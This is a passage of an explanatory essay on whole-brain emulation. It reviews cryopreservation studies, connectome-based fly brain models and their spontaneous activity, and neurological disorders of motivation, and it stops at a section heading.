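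*Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of the original experimenters co-wrote, says that nobody has independently replicated the result. Vita-More also had an interest in promoting cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals*, an article for the magazine *Cryonics*, she called showing that memory survives preservation at low temperatures a crucial step for the practice. A lasting response to one smell, in an animal with about 300 neurons, is also much simpler than a human memory.

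The evidence from mammals is better controlled, but it concerns tissue, not remembered experiences. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of adult mouse brain and whole mouse brains in place, then tested the hippocampus. According to the university's announcement, *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (FAU, 2026), the team cooled the tissue to −130 °C, and the thawed tissue could again process the kind of electrical stimulation researchers use to study learning.

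German told BBC Science Focus that the circuits recovered almost normal function after a complete stop, and that the study was a proof of principle, not a way to suspend a whole animal. The recovery was short-term, and no mouse woke up, so the experiment couldn't test whether any memory from a mouse's life had survived.

Human tissue can also recover. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* describes tests on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. After vitrification and rewarming, their electrical activity was similar to that of organoids that had never been vitrified. This shows that human neurons can restart after their chemistry has stopped, but not whether memories would survive, because organoids have no life history to remember.

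### What the restarts leave open

All these brains and pieces of brain restarted with their own molecules in place. Pumps in each cell's membrane moved charged atoms back to the correct side, which restored the voltages. The ion channels and receptors were still in position, so each neuron responded to its inputs much as before. In an emulation, the modeller has to write equations for what the pumps and channels do and find the right numbers for those equations.

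The evidence from surgery and freezing supports leaving out the first two rows of the table but not the others, because the patients, worms and slices lost very little of what those rows list. Nobody has seen a brain restart with its wiring intact and its proteins scrambled, so we can't yet tell whether wiring is enough.

Even the first two rows involve some loss. *Structural brain preservation* cites much the same evidence to argue that long-term memory and personality don't need continuous activity, but adds that short-term recall probably depends on passing states of brain cells that no current method preserves. An upload would probably wake without remembering what it had last been thinking about.

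The emulation might lose other recent memories too. Drugs that block protein production disrupt memory formation if an animal receives them during or shortly after learning, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that these drugs have had no effect on recall when given six or more days later. Death also stops protein production, so memories from shortly before someone's death might exist only as incomplete chemical changes, which a model of the wiring would not include.

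### Whether wiring is enough

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that copying the connectome would not copy the mind. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons work. These chemicals can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit, and in *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. The connectome also leaves out hormones. A drug can put someone to sleep or make them excited within minutes, probably without altering the wiring.

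Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. The first is that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, in which case an emulation on a computer wouldn't be conscious. He doesn't claim to know this is true. The second is that what matters is still the brain's functional organisation, but at a level below the neuron, perhaps far below. An emulation would then be possible in principle but would need much more data. It would also lose its main attraction, which was that modellers could copy a brain without understanding most of it.

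Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so if the missing chemistry is what makes things feel good or bad, an upload might have no desires. He argues that without motivation, it would do nothing on its own. This is a much better reason to expect an inert upload than the complaint that data is only data, because it is based on something in the brain that the data might lack.

Mandelbaum's argument is strong against a model built from wiring alone. But the "minimal brain emulation" that Zanichelli and colleagues define already includes several interacting neuromodulator systems, and most of the experts polled at the Oxford workshop expected to need at least spiking neurons, if not the chemistry around them. Mandelbaum's challenge to both groups is mainly about the resources an emulation would need, and they can't dismiss it, because Zanichelli and colleagues themselves say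 that most current models still omit neuromodulation.

The example of drugs proves less than it may seem to. A sedative calms an anxious person for a few hours, and then the anxiety returns. The calm was part of the brain's state during those hours, but the usual anxiety must depend on something that lasted through the sedation, such as how many neurons release a given chemical, where those neurons lead, and which receptors the receiving cells have. Fixed tissue may well preserve all of this. The wiring diagram shows where the neurons lead, but recording the receptors requires a method that can detect molecules.

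Experiments on worms show that a wiring diagram can miss a lot. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on neurons one at a time in *C. elegans* and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Chemicals released outside the synapses carried some of the signals, and they could reach neurons not directly connected to the one switched on. Researchers have had a wiring diagram for *C. elegans* longer than for any other animal, so a poor diagram alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

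### Memory inside the cell

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel goes further and doubts that synapses store memories. Animals remember quantities, such as how far they have walked from the nest or how long food takes to arrive after a signal, and use them in calculations. Gallistel argues that nobody has explained how a change in synaptic strength could store a number that the brain can later retrieve and calculate with. He thinks memories are more likely stored in a molecule inside the neuron, much as inherited information is stored in DNA. If he is right, an emulation that copied the wiring perfectly might still lack much of what the person had learned.

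In 2015, Nagoya University reported that researchers had found a mechanism for "single-cell memory" in *C. elegans* and studied it at the molecular level in cultured cells. The university still describes synaptic change as essential to memory, so the finding suggests that single cells may store something in addition to what synapses store.

*Extracellular vesicles aid in the transfer of long-term associative memory* describes an experiment in which worms learned to avoid a smell that was paired with heat. When the experimenters washed the worms during the twenty hours of rest after training, the worms no longer showed the memory. The experimenters concluded that the memory needed something the animals release into their surroundings. Because the washing came soon after training, the released substance may be needed only to form the memory, not to keep it. Still, a wiring diagram would not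 have shown this dependence.

An upload might still be possible if memories are stored in molecules, since good fixation is expected to preserve RNA and proteins. But the scanner would have to identify these molecules inside billions of cells, and modellers would have to know how neurons read them. Modellers have a rough idea of how a synapse affects the next neuron, but nobody knows how a neuron would read a number stored in a molecule.

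### What neuroscientists believe

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists where they think memories are stored. Of the 312 who responded, 33 were specialists in memory traces and 279 were listed in the booklets of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details.

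They agreed much less about what one could do with a preserved brain. Asked whether a perfect static snapshot, including its molecules, would be enough to read out at least one specific memory, 45.6 per cent said yes and 32.1 per cent said no. When respondents could choose what else might be necessary, the most common answer was recordings of changing neural activity (46.5 per cent). Their median estimate was 41 per cent for the chance that a brain preserved by the aldehyde method holds enough information to decode some memories. The answers clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent, so few respondents seem to have believed a figure close to the median.

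Respondents also estimated the chance that modellers with a structural map of an animal's brain could, in theory, make an emulation with the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 per cent if the modellers only had recordings of activity from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal, made before its death. On this view, anyone who wanted to be uploaded would benefit from having their brain activity recorded while alive.

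The survey measures opinion, and its response rates were low, at 12.1 per cent for the specialists and 7.3 per cent for the others. One of its three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation, although the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory. In written comments, some people who had agreed that memories are in the synapses called their own answers "wild speculation". A majority also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases, so many neuroscientists who favour synapses would not expect an ordinary electron microscope scan to be enough. The two majority views are compatible, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors.

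### Choosing the first state

Even with a good update rule and a scan with enough molecular detail, modellers would have to choose a starting value for every voltage and chemical level that the scan doesn't show. Nobody has done this for an emulated mammal, so the following is a plan partly based on biological evidence.

For the fastest quantities, a rough guess should do. In a very simple model of a single neuron without input, the voltage V returns to its resting value like this:

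V(t) = V_rest + (V₀ − V_rest) e^(−t/τ)

Here V₀ is the modeller's starting guess, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the error fades. With τ at 20 milliseconds, a plausible value for a neuron, only 1 per cent of the error is left after 92 milliseconds. The modeller could therefore start every neuron near its resting voltage, and the errors would fade as the model ran.

This works badly for slow quantities. If the level of some neuromodulator follows the same equation with a τ of ten minutes, the error takes 46 minutes to shrink to 1 per cent. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so at that rate those 46 minutes would take almost four days. A protein change that lasts for days would take too long to simulate. Modellers therefore need good estimates of the slow quantities, from the tissue itself or from living people in a similar condition, such as lying awake in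 a quiet room.

Errors in the starting state are also more serious in a network than in a single neuron, because they spread from cell to cell. If the network is chaotic, two runs that start from slightly different voltages will soon differ in the timing of every spike. This is harmless as long as both runs behave as the person might have, but a starting state that is wrong enough could make the network fall silent or fire uncontrollably.

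### Letting the model settle

The next step is to run the model with little input and see whether its activity becomes normal. *Weakly Correlated Local Cortical State Switches under Anesthesia* points out that real brains' ability to return to normal activity is surprising, because complicated systems like them can change their behaviour permanently after a disturbance. Yet brains usually recover from seizures within hours, and millions of patients recover from anaesthesia.

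Hudson, Calderon and colleagues (2014), in *Recovery of consciousness is mediated by a network of discrete metastable activity states*, studied how rats regain consciousness after anaesthesia. They slowly lowered the concentration of anaesthetic the rats were breathing until the animals woke, while recording electrical activity from several brain regions. The brain jumped between distinct patterns of activity, each of which could last for minutes, rather than moving steadily towards waking. Some jumps never occurred. A few patterns acted as hubs, connecting groups of patterns that had no direct route between them.

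A brain has too many possible patterns of activity to return to waking by trying them at random. Hudson and colleagues found that recovery stays within a small part of that range, so an emulation with the right parameters might also reach waking activity from a rough starting point. It may need more time if it looks stuck after thirty seconds, because it could be in an intermediate pattern that a real brain would leave after a few minutes.

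An anaesthetised rat is an imperfect guide to starting an emulation, because its brain never stops and its chemistry is complete. *Metastability of Neuronal Dynamics during General Anesthesia* notes that nobody had properly tested whether these distinct patterns occur with other anaesthetics and in other species, although published recordings from monkeys and humans suggest that they do.

Part of the recovery comes from neurons adjusting themselves. *Unbiased Segmentation and Multifeature Classification of Cortical Neuronal Activity Reveals Complex Dynamics* describes how average firing rates return to their earlier range after anaesthesia, though some neurons first fire more than normal for a short time. A model will do the same only if its update rule includes whatever cells use to regulate their own firing. If a modeller leaves that out, perhaps because it makes no difference in a ten-second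 test, the emulation may be unable to recover from a bad start.

In a model with plasticity, activity changes the connections, so half an hour of abnormal activity at startup could damage the memories that the scan was meant to preserve. The modeller could hold the long-term connection strengths fixed until the model's activity looks normal, then allow them to change. If the activity never becomes normal, the modeller can reload the original scan and try other starting values. If hundreds of different starts all end with no activity, the fault probably lies in the parameters or the update rule.

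### Adding input and checking the result

The modeller should introduce input gradually, because a full scene with voices and movement could push an unsettled model into activity that no living brain would show. The first inputs could be single brief stimuli, such as a simulated tap on the wrist, to check whether the response reaches the right part of the cortex after the right delay. The surgical patients are a precedent for this, since their brains responded to stimulation before their EEG was continuous. The modeller could then add a dim, quiet room, and later conversation.

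At each stage the modeller would compare the emulation's activity with recordings of waking brains, but the recordings available for people are poor. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recordings of single neurons in humans come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes. EEG covers the whole brain but mixes together the activity of vast numbers of cells. Neuromodulator sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of known chemical signals.

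An emulation of a human could therefore match every available recording and still be wrong in ways nobody could detect. A normal waking EEG would show that the model was in something like a waking state, but one person's EEG looks much like another's, so a normal one would be weak evidence that the right person had woken up.

Researchers could run a stricter test on small animals by teaching an animal something, preserving and scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation remembers it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that, if this ever works, changing the emulation could show which features memory depends on. For example, modellers could give every neuron the same receptors, or replace each synapse's measured strength with an average, and see which change makes the memory disappear.

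## Would a running emulation do anything without input?

A computer can run an emulation for hours without anything happening in it. If every neuron is at rest and the update rule keeps resting neurons at rest, each new state is the same as the last. But a network can also start firing by itself, as the toy network with a constant internal input did. A living brain behaves much more like that network, but the best-known model of a whole fly brain stays silent without input.

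### A silent fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using the wiring of an adult fly. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Input raises or lowers its voltage, which leaks back to a resting level when the input stops. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Between spikes, two equations determine what a neuron does:

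dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the combined effect of its recent input, in millivolts. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV. The time constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by W_syn times the number of synapses between the two. It rises if the other neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory.

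W_syn, the effect of a single synapse, is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work. They set W_syn at 0.275 mV so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis for feeding.

A single synapse has very little effect. If a resting neuron receives a single burst of input from many synapses at once, then according to the equations its voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later, after rising by about 16 per cent of the jump in g. To rise the 7 mV to the threshold, the neuron needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or fewer if more input arrives before the first has faded.

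Without input, g is 0 and v equals V_rest, so neither value changes. Every neuron has a baseline firing rate of 0 Hz, and the brain stays silent until an experimenter makes some of its neurons fire.

Even with input, most of the model's neurons remain silent. When Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 10 Hz, 45 of the 127,400 neurons fired. At 200 Hz the number rose to 455, still less than 0.4 per cent.

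They also tested whether the response depended on the real wiring by randomly shuffling the connection weights. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had chosen W_syn to make MN9 respond with the real weights. Their predictions about living flies are better evidence. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would activate MN9 when driven at 50 Hz, and 10 of the 11 made real flies lift the proboscis. Of all 164 predictions they could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent without this screen, in which most cell types had no effect.

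A model can accurately predict how a brain responds to a taste and still do nothing without taste input.

### Why the silence is a modelling choice

Shiu and colleagues assumed the baseline firing rate of 0 Hz rather than deriving it from the wiring. This assumption makes the model easy to interpret, since any spike must trace back to the neurons the experimenter stimulated. But they list it among the model's limitations, and it probably explains some of the model's errors.

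One of the model's mistakes involves three types of neuron called Phantom, Scapula and Roundup. In living flies, activating Phantom makes the proboscis extend, although Phantom appears to be inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup, and that Phantom releases Roundup by silencing Scapula. This can't happen in the model because Scapula is already silent. A brain that controls its actions partly by lifting inhibition needs some neurons to be firing beforehand.

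Later models extend the same approach without changing its neurons. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons that keeps the published parameters and controls a virtual body. Smells and approaching objects set the firing rates of the network's sensory neurons.

### Flies in an empty white drum

Living flies act even when they have nothing to react to. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued fruit flies to small hooks so that they could beat their wings but not go anywhere, and measured how hard each fly tried to turn. Thirteen flies flew for half an hour in a blank, evenly lit white drum, and the view didn't change when they tried to turn. They still kept producing short bursts of turning force, which correspond to the sharp turns of free flight.

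Maye and colleagues wanted to know if these turns were just noise in a brain that otherwise only responds to stimuli. If they were, then in the simplest case they would come at random moments with a constant average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies had too many long gaps between turns to fit this pattern.

A random process can also produce long gaps if its average rate varies at random. The order of the gaps in such a process carries no information, so shuffling them should make no difference. Maye and colleagues found that shuffling made no detectable difference for a simulated process of this kind but did for the flies, which suggests that the timing of a turn depends partly on earlier turns. They also tried to forecast each fly's turning force from its past values, and nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, did better than linear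 ones.

"Order in Spontaneous Behavior" concludes that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a set of circuits that starts turns by itself and operates in an unstable range, where small differences grow. According to the paper, noise contributes to the variation in the fly's turning but is not the main source.

The experiment is strong evidence that a fly can act without any change in its surroundings, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the tests rule out only some kinds of noise. Maye and colleagues also built a simulated agent from three linked nonlinear generators. They could adjust it so that its turns looked like a fly's or so that it showed the fly's nonlinear pattern, but not both at once. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a later reanalysis of the flight data, also describes the behaviour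 as low in randomness.

Even an unchanging world provides input. The flies could see the light and presumably feel their wings beating. They may have been trying to escape, as Maye and colleagues suggest. Anyone who says an emulation has "no input" should therefore specify whether its senses receive a constant signal or no signal.

When there is something to see, vision seems to control most of a fly's turns. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single quantity calculated from what a fly sees in flight could explain 93 per cent of its turning decisions. The two results are compatible, because an animal can generate turns internally even if vision overrides them most of the time.

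Young zebrafish also move without a prompt. In uniform surroundings they swim in short bouts, on average one every 1.22 seconds. *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion* reports that they tend to make several turns in one direction before switching to the other, instead of choosing left or right afresh each time.

### What keeps a brain active

A small change is enough to make the silent fly model fire. Suppose every neuron receives a constant background input of c millivolts, so that its voltage moves towards −52 + c. If c is less than 7, the voltage never reaches the threshold and the neuron stays silent. If c is 10, the voltage reaches the threshold in about 24 milliseconds. A neuron in this model is inactive for 2.2 milliseconds after each spike, so it fires about 38 times a second for as long as the simulation runs.

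In a living brain, a neuron may receive such background input from other neurons that are always active. Some neurons, called pacemaker cells, don't need it because their own ion channels repeatedly bring them to the threshold. These cells control some of the most reliable rhythms in the body. Cells in the preBötzinger complex, which controls breathing in vertebrates, fire in bursts even when cut off from the rest of their network (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025, *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*).

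Neurons also sometimes fire by chance. Ion channels open and close at random, and synapses sometimes release a little transmitter when no spike has arrived. Most of these events fade with no effect, but occasionally several coincide and push a neuron over its firing threshold.

Connections that loop back can then keep the activity going. In the toy network, A and B passed a single spike back and forth forever, but could not have produced the first one. Such a loop needs a pacemaker, background input or a chance event to start it.

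A connectome shows the loops, but Kyllmann and Keesey point out that it doesn't show how excitable a neuron's membrane is. To emulate a pacemaker cell, the modeller would also need to know which ion channels the cell has.

### Three neurons that make a walking rhythm

Some neural circuits, called central pattern generators, turn a steady signal into a rhythm. Neuroscientists have long suspected that one underlies walking. Pugliese and colleagues looked for it in a model of 4,604 neurons that control a fly's front legs. Nobody has measured most of these neurons' electrical properties, so the researchers drew values at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation with new values. They applied a constant input to 933 excitatory neurons that run down from the brain, one at a time. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. Among the best was DNg100, which makes living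 flies walk, even decapitated ones.

To find the source of the rhythm, they silenced neurons one by one and permanently removed any that the rhythm could do without. In 62 per cent of 1,024 attempts, the same three were left: two excitatory neurons, E1 and E2, and an inhibitory one, I1. The main cycle works like this:

1. DNg100 excites E1, and E1 excites E2.
2. E2 excites I1, which after a short delay inhibits both E1 and E2.
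3. With E2 quiet, I1 loses its own input and stops firing.
4. DNg100, which has been firing all along, excites E1 again.

No neuron in the model can produce bursts by itself, so the rhythm comes from the connections between neurons. Real neurons might also be able to burst on their own, but only electrical recordings could show whether they can.

In living, headless flies, stronger stimulation of DNg100 with light produced faster stepping, as the full model had predicted, although the three-neuron circuit alone doesn't reproduce this. A second team traced connections instead of simulating them and found a network of five neurons, only one of which is in the three-neuron circuit. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), neither team knows exactly why the two circuits differ, and it is unclear whether the finding applies to mammals.

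The circuit stops when DNg100 stops firing. It can explain why a fly's legs move rhythmically but not why the fly started walking, because something else has to make DNg100 fire. In a brain model with a baseline firing rate of 0 Hz, DNg100 would not fire until an experimenter intervened.

### Silence, rest and seizure

Adding sources of activity creates a new problem, because neurons excite one another. If each spike causes σ further spikes on average, one spontaneous spike leads to a total of 1 + σ + σ² + … spikes. This sum equals 1/(1 − σ) if σ is less than 1, and grows without limit if σ is 1 or more.

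| σ | Spikes that follow from one spontaneous spike, including itself | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | stays nearly silent, and signals die out quickly |
| 0.9 | 10 | flickers steadily |
| 0.99 | 100 | produces long bursts |
| 1.1 | no limit (about 14,000 in the hundredth round alone) | runs away until the neurons can't fire any faster |

If σ is proportional to the strength of the synapses, strengthening them by a tenth raises σ from 0.9 to 0.99 and makes the network ten times as active. Strengthening them by another tenth pushes σ above 1, and activity then keeps growing. The calculation is crude, since σ changes from moment to moment in a real network, but it shows why the workable range can be narrow.

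Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* when they tried to give their fly model, Flysim, a resting state. Flysim has 20,089 neurons and about a million connections. It predates the complete fly connectome, so they inferred the connections from how close the branches of different neurons lay in microscope images, each from a different fly.

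Every neuron in Flysim receives a small random current, which keeps its voltage fluctuating around −60 mV, usually by about 3 mV. The firing threshold is −45 mV, so a neuron without input from other neurons fires only about once every four minutes, but across the whole network that comes to about 80 spikes a second.

These few spikes were enough to set off something like a seizure. With inhibition and excitation set at equal strength, the average firing rate rose to nearly 100 Hz within a second. Huang and colleagues then strengthened inhibition, eventually to 100 times the strength of excitation. This delayed the runaway activity but didn't prevent it, and once it had started it never stopped. They suggest this is because some excitatory neurons receive very little inhibition, however strong each inhibitory synapse is, and because inhibitory neurons direct much of their inhibition at one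 another.

Short-term depression helped. This is a temporary weakening of synapses that neuroscientists have observed in many animals, including flies. Each spike uses up some of the transmitter a synapse has ready to release, and the supply takes time to recover. The busiest synapses therefore weaken the most, which lowers σ just when activity is rising. When Huang and colleagues set the recovery time above 125 milliseconds, seizure-like activity took up at most half of a ten-second run. At 600 milliseconds, the model alternated between quiet periods and bursts of varying length.

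A network with the same neurons but randomly rewired connections received the same treatment and continued to have seizures, even with a recovery time of a full second. This bears on the suspicion that an emulation's activity comes from the software rather than the scan. Flysim's software does supply the random current needed to start any activity, but the current has no pattern, and the network's response to it depends on how the neurons connect.

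A model called "stable" here may spend up to half its time in something like a seizure, so the word is generous, although Huang and colleagues set a low threshold for seizures by counting any rapid surge in the average firing rate above 1 Hz. They also left out the synapses of 2,770 neurons that probably release neuromodulators, and left tests of the model's responses for a later phase. Flysim shows that a network with roughly a fly's wiring can stay active on its own, but not that its activity resembles a living fly's.

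In *Balance and information propagation in a brain-wide circuit model of Drosophila*, a doctoral thesis on the same model, Wang (2019) found that outside signals spread efficiently only in a narrow range of settings between silence and hyperactivity. Below this range the network suppresses signals, and above it the network amplifies them uncontrollably. Wang also found that a small set of excitatory loops strongly influences the whole brain. Inhibiting these loops calmed a hyperactive model, and stimulating them made a calm one unstable.

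A modeller who sets all the synapses in an emulation slightly too weak would get a silent brain, and might wrongly conclude that emulations need someone to make them act. Setting them slightly too strong could cause a seizure. To avoid both, an emulation would need the same self-regulation that helps living brains recover from anaesthesia.

### Fitting a model to a resting brain

In 2022, Higuchi and colleagues modelled about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons with more realistic equations for the ion channels, and compared the model's activity with experimental recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that both this model and Flysim had limited power to predict what particular neurons do, because neither had a complete connectome.

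Newer work starts from the complete connectome. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes BrainTrace, a method that trains a spiking model of the fly's brain at rest. The model represents the activity of each brain region and how activity in different regions rises and falls together. Matching resting activity is better evidence of realism than merely avoiding seizures. But the match is partly a product of the training, so it doesn't show that the wiring alone would have produced the same activity.

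The same problem with synaptic strength arises in human-scale models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a simplified spiking model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, which is not a copy of any particular person's brain. The model's activity agreed well with recordings of spikes from the frontal lobe and with brain scans of resting people, but only after the modellers made the synapses between distant areas much stronger.

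### Activity without a goal

If an emulation's neurons fired only in response to a present stimulus, everything it did would be a reaction. Unprompted behaviour therefore requires some activity that the model generates itself. This activity need not be continuous in every part of the brain, since a slow chemical change could build up while a neuron is silent and eventually make it fire. But if nothing in the emulation changes from one step to the next without input, it will never act unprompted.

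A faithful emulation would have this activity without anyone giving it a task, if the modeller included the pacemakers, random events and self-adjusting synapses.

But an emulation's neurons can fire without it having a goal. Flysim at rest isn't working towards any outcome. Disturbing it changes its activity, but it doesn't try another way of achieving anything. Similarly, during a seizure, a brain can be far more active than usual while the person does nothing purposeful.

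The walking rhythm shows the same gap between moving and wanting to get somewhere, because it runs even when it cannot take the fly anywhere. The second team stimulated DNg100 in headless flies suspended in the air, and in flies whose legs they had cut off halfway along the upper segment. The Transmitter reports that both groups made walking movements, with the shortened legs moving as far as they could.

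The intact flies in the white drum are a harder case. Maye and colleagues note that the flies' turns resemble an efficient search for rare, scattered things, so the flies may have been looking for a way out. But a simple generator with no aim could produce the same pattern, so the turns alone can't show whether they were. Better evidence would be what a fly does when an exit appears, and whether it keeps trying when something blocks the way.

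An emulation could therefore pass every test of resting activity and still lack whatever turns activity into action. Similarly, some patients with brain injuries are awake and have firing neurons but rarely start doing anything.

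## What makes a brain act on its own behalf?

In the 1980s, French neurologists began to describe patients who did almost nothing on their own but could do most things when asked. One was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and good food. After several tiny strokes deep in his brain, he would sit motionless and silent in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, which he answered briefly and sensibly. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he said he had been thinking of nothing. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) reports that he stayed like this for more than seven years and never started a conversation.

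Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, define the condition as a failure to activate one's own mental processes that is completely reversible by outside stimulation. It affects thought and feeling as well as action. Patients with it closely resemble the uploaded mind that people imagine waiting for instructions.

### Idle until someone asks

The idleness can be extreme. One morning in Corsica, a young woman's parents left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest, and after sunset they found her in the same place. Another time she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she didn't follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved. A patient in Laplane and Dubois's paper spent 45 minutes at a lawn mower without starting to mow. A retired policeman in Habib's account never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating.

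A person can lose the drive to act without being paralysed or unintelligent. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes on both sides of his brain. His strength, coordination and IQ were normal. He had been outgoing and keen on music, but when he moved flat he didn't set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

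The patients don't seem depressed either, since they report no sadness. The professor said he did things "just because I ought to". A 70-year-old teacher in Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* knew that her nephew's death was tragic, but said it would once have devastated her and now was not such a big deal.

Prompting works only while it continues. A travelling salesman with two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, got up and dressed when hospital staff encouraged him, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. Habib adds that in some cases even prompting fails. Patients who do respond to a request don't always perform well. The professor, whose memory and general intelligence were intact, did very badly on a test that required him to discover a rule for sorting cards.

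Some patients also start things that are no use to them. One lay in bed counting the ceiling tiles over and over, according to Scientific American, and others repeatedly switched a light on and off. Their brains could still produce unprompted behaviour, but the patients couldn't name a purpose for it.

*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients with other brain injuries who talk about their goals and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. An upload might likewise describe its ambitions convincingly but do nothing about them.

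### A loop through the middle of the brain

The strokes and poisonings behind these cases damaged several different places, but the places belong to one circuit. It runs between the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside:

1. An area of the cortex sends signals to the striatum, the main entrance to the basal ganglia. The caudate nucleus and the putamen are parts of it.
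2. The striatum sends signals to the globus pallidus.
3. The pallidum sends signals to the thalamus.
4. The thalamus sends signals back to the cortex.

Several such loops run side by side. One mainly serves movement and another thinking. A third, the limbic loop, starts in the anterior cingulate, part of the frontal cortex, and passes through the lower striatum, which also receives signals about emotional significance and past experience. In a model he calls speculative, Habib proposes that the limbic loop drives the other two, so if it stops, movement and thought stop too, even though their own circuits are undamaged.

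One of his patients provides good evidence for the loop. A stroke damaged the man's right caudate nucleus, and several years later another damaged nerve fibres in his left frontal lobe. He lost his motivation only after the second stroke, which left the circuit broken at a different point on each side.

The case of a man known as LD also suggests that drive and planning depend on partly separate loops. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. At first he didn't speak or start anything on his own, and he described "complete mental emptiness". Three years later he was choosing films, going shopping and having dreams again. His scores for loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent, but he still had trouble planning anything complicated. Most of the damage was in the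 upper part of his basal ganglia, and the lower part, which belongs to the limbic loop, had largely survived.

In the standard account of the loop, many cells in the pallidum fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus. The striatum permits an action by briefly silencing some of them. The fly model has no resting activity to interrupt, so it couldn't start an action this way. But the standard account must be incomplete, because it implies that destroying the pallidum should make people more active, whereas it made these patients inert.

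### Silent patients and sleeping sickness

In akinetic mutism, a more severe condition, a patient is awake and may follow people with their eyes but hardly moves or speaks, even when asked a question. *Persistent Akinetic Mutism After Bilateral Paramedian Thalamic Infarction* describes a formerly active man who, after strokes on both sides of the thalamus, seemed to lose even "the need itself for any psychic activity". Some neurologists regard the inertia of patients like the professor as a milder form of akinetic mutism.

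A silent patient may still understand a good deal. In 1983, Damasio and Van Hoesen described a woman who developed akinetic mutism after a frontal lobe stroke and later recovered. She said afterwards that she could follow conversations but hadn't replied because she had nothing to say and nothing mattered. If an upload had a similar fault, its makers might conclude that the copying had failed completely, even though most of the person's mind was there.

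The most famous recoveries were among survivors of encephalitis lethargica, a brain inflammation that spread around the world in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Many of them later developed a severe form of parkinsonism, and some spent decades almost motionless in hospitals. The disease had destroyed many of the cells that make dopamine. In 1969, the neurologist Oliver Sacks began giving a group of these patients L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine. As he recounts in *Awakenings* (1973), people who had barely moved or spoken for years started to walk, talk and take an interest in the world. In many of them, the drug later caused tics, agitation or wild swings between activity and immobility.

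Sacks had no untreated comparison group, but so many people were unlikely to have recovered by chance after decades of immobility. Their memories and skills had survived, but a missing chemical had kept the patients from using them. The patients are less clear evidence about motivation, because parkinsonism also makes movement itself difficult. But people with parkinsonism haven't always lost the ability to move. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* notes that people with Parkinson's disease who can barely move may suddenly run in an emergency.

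### Mice that starve beside food

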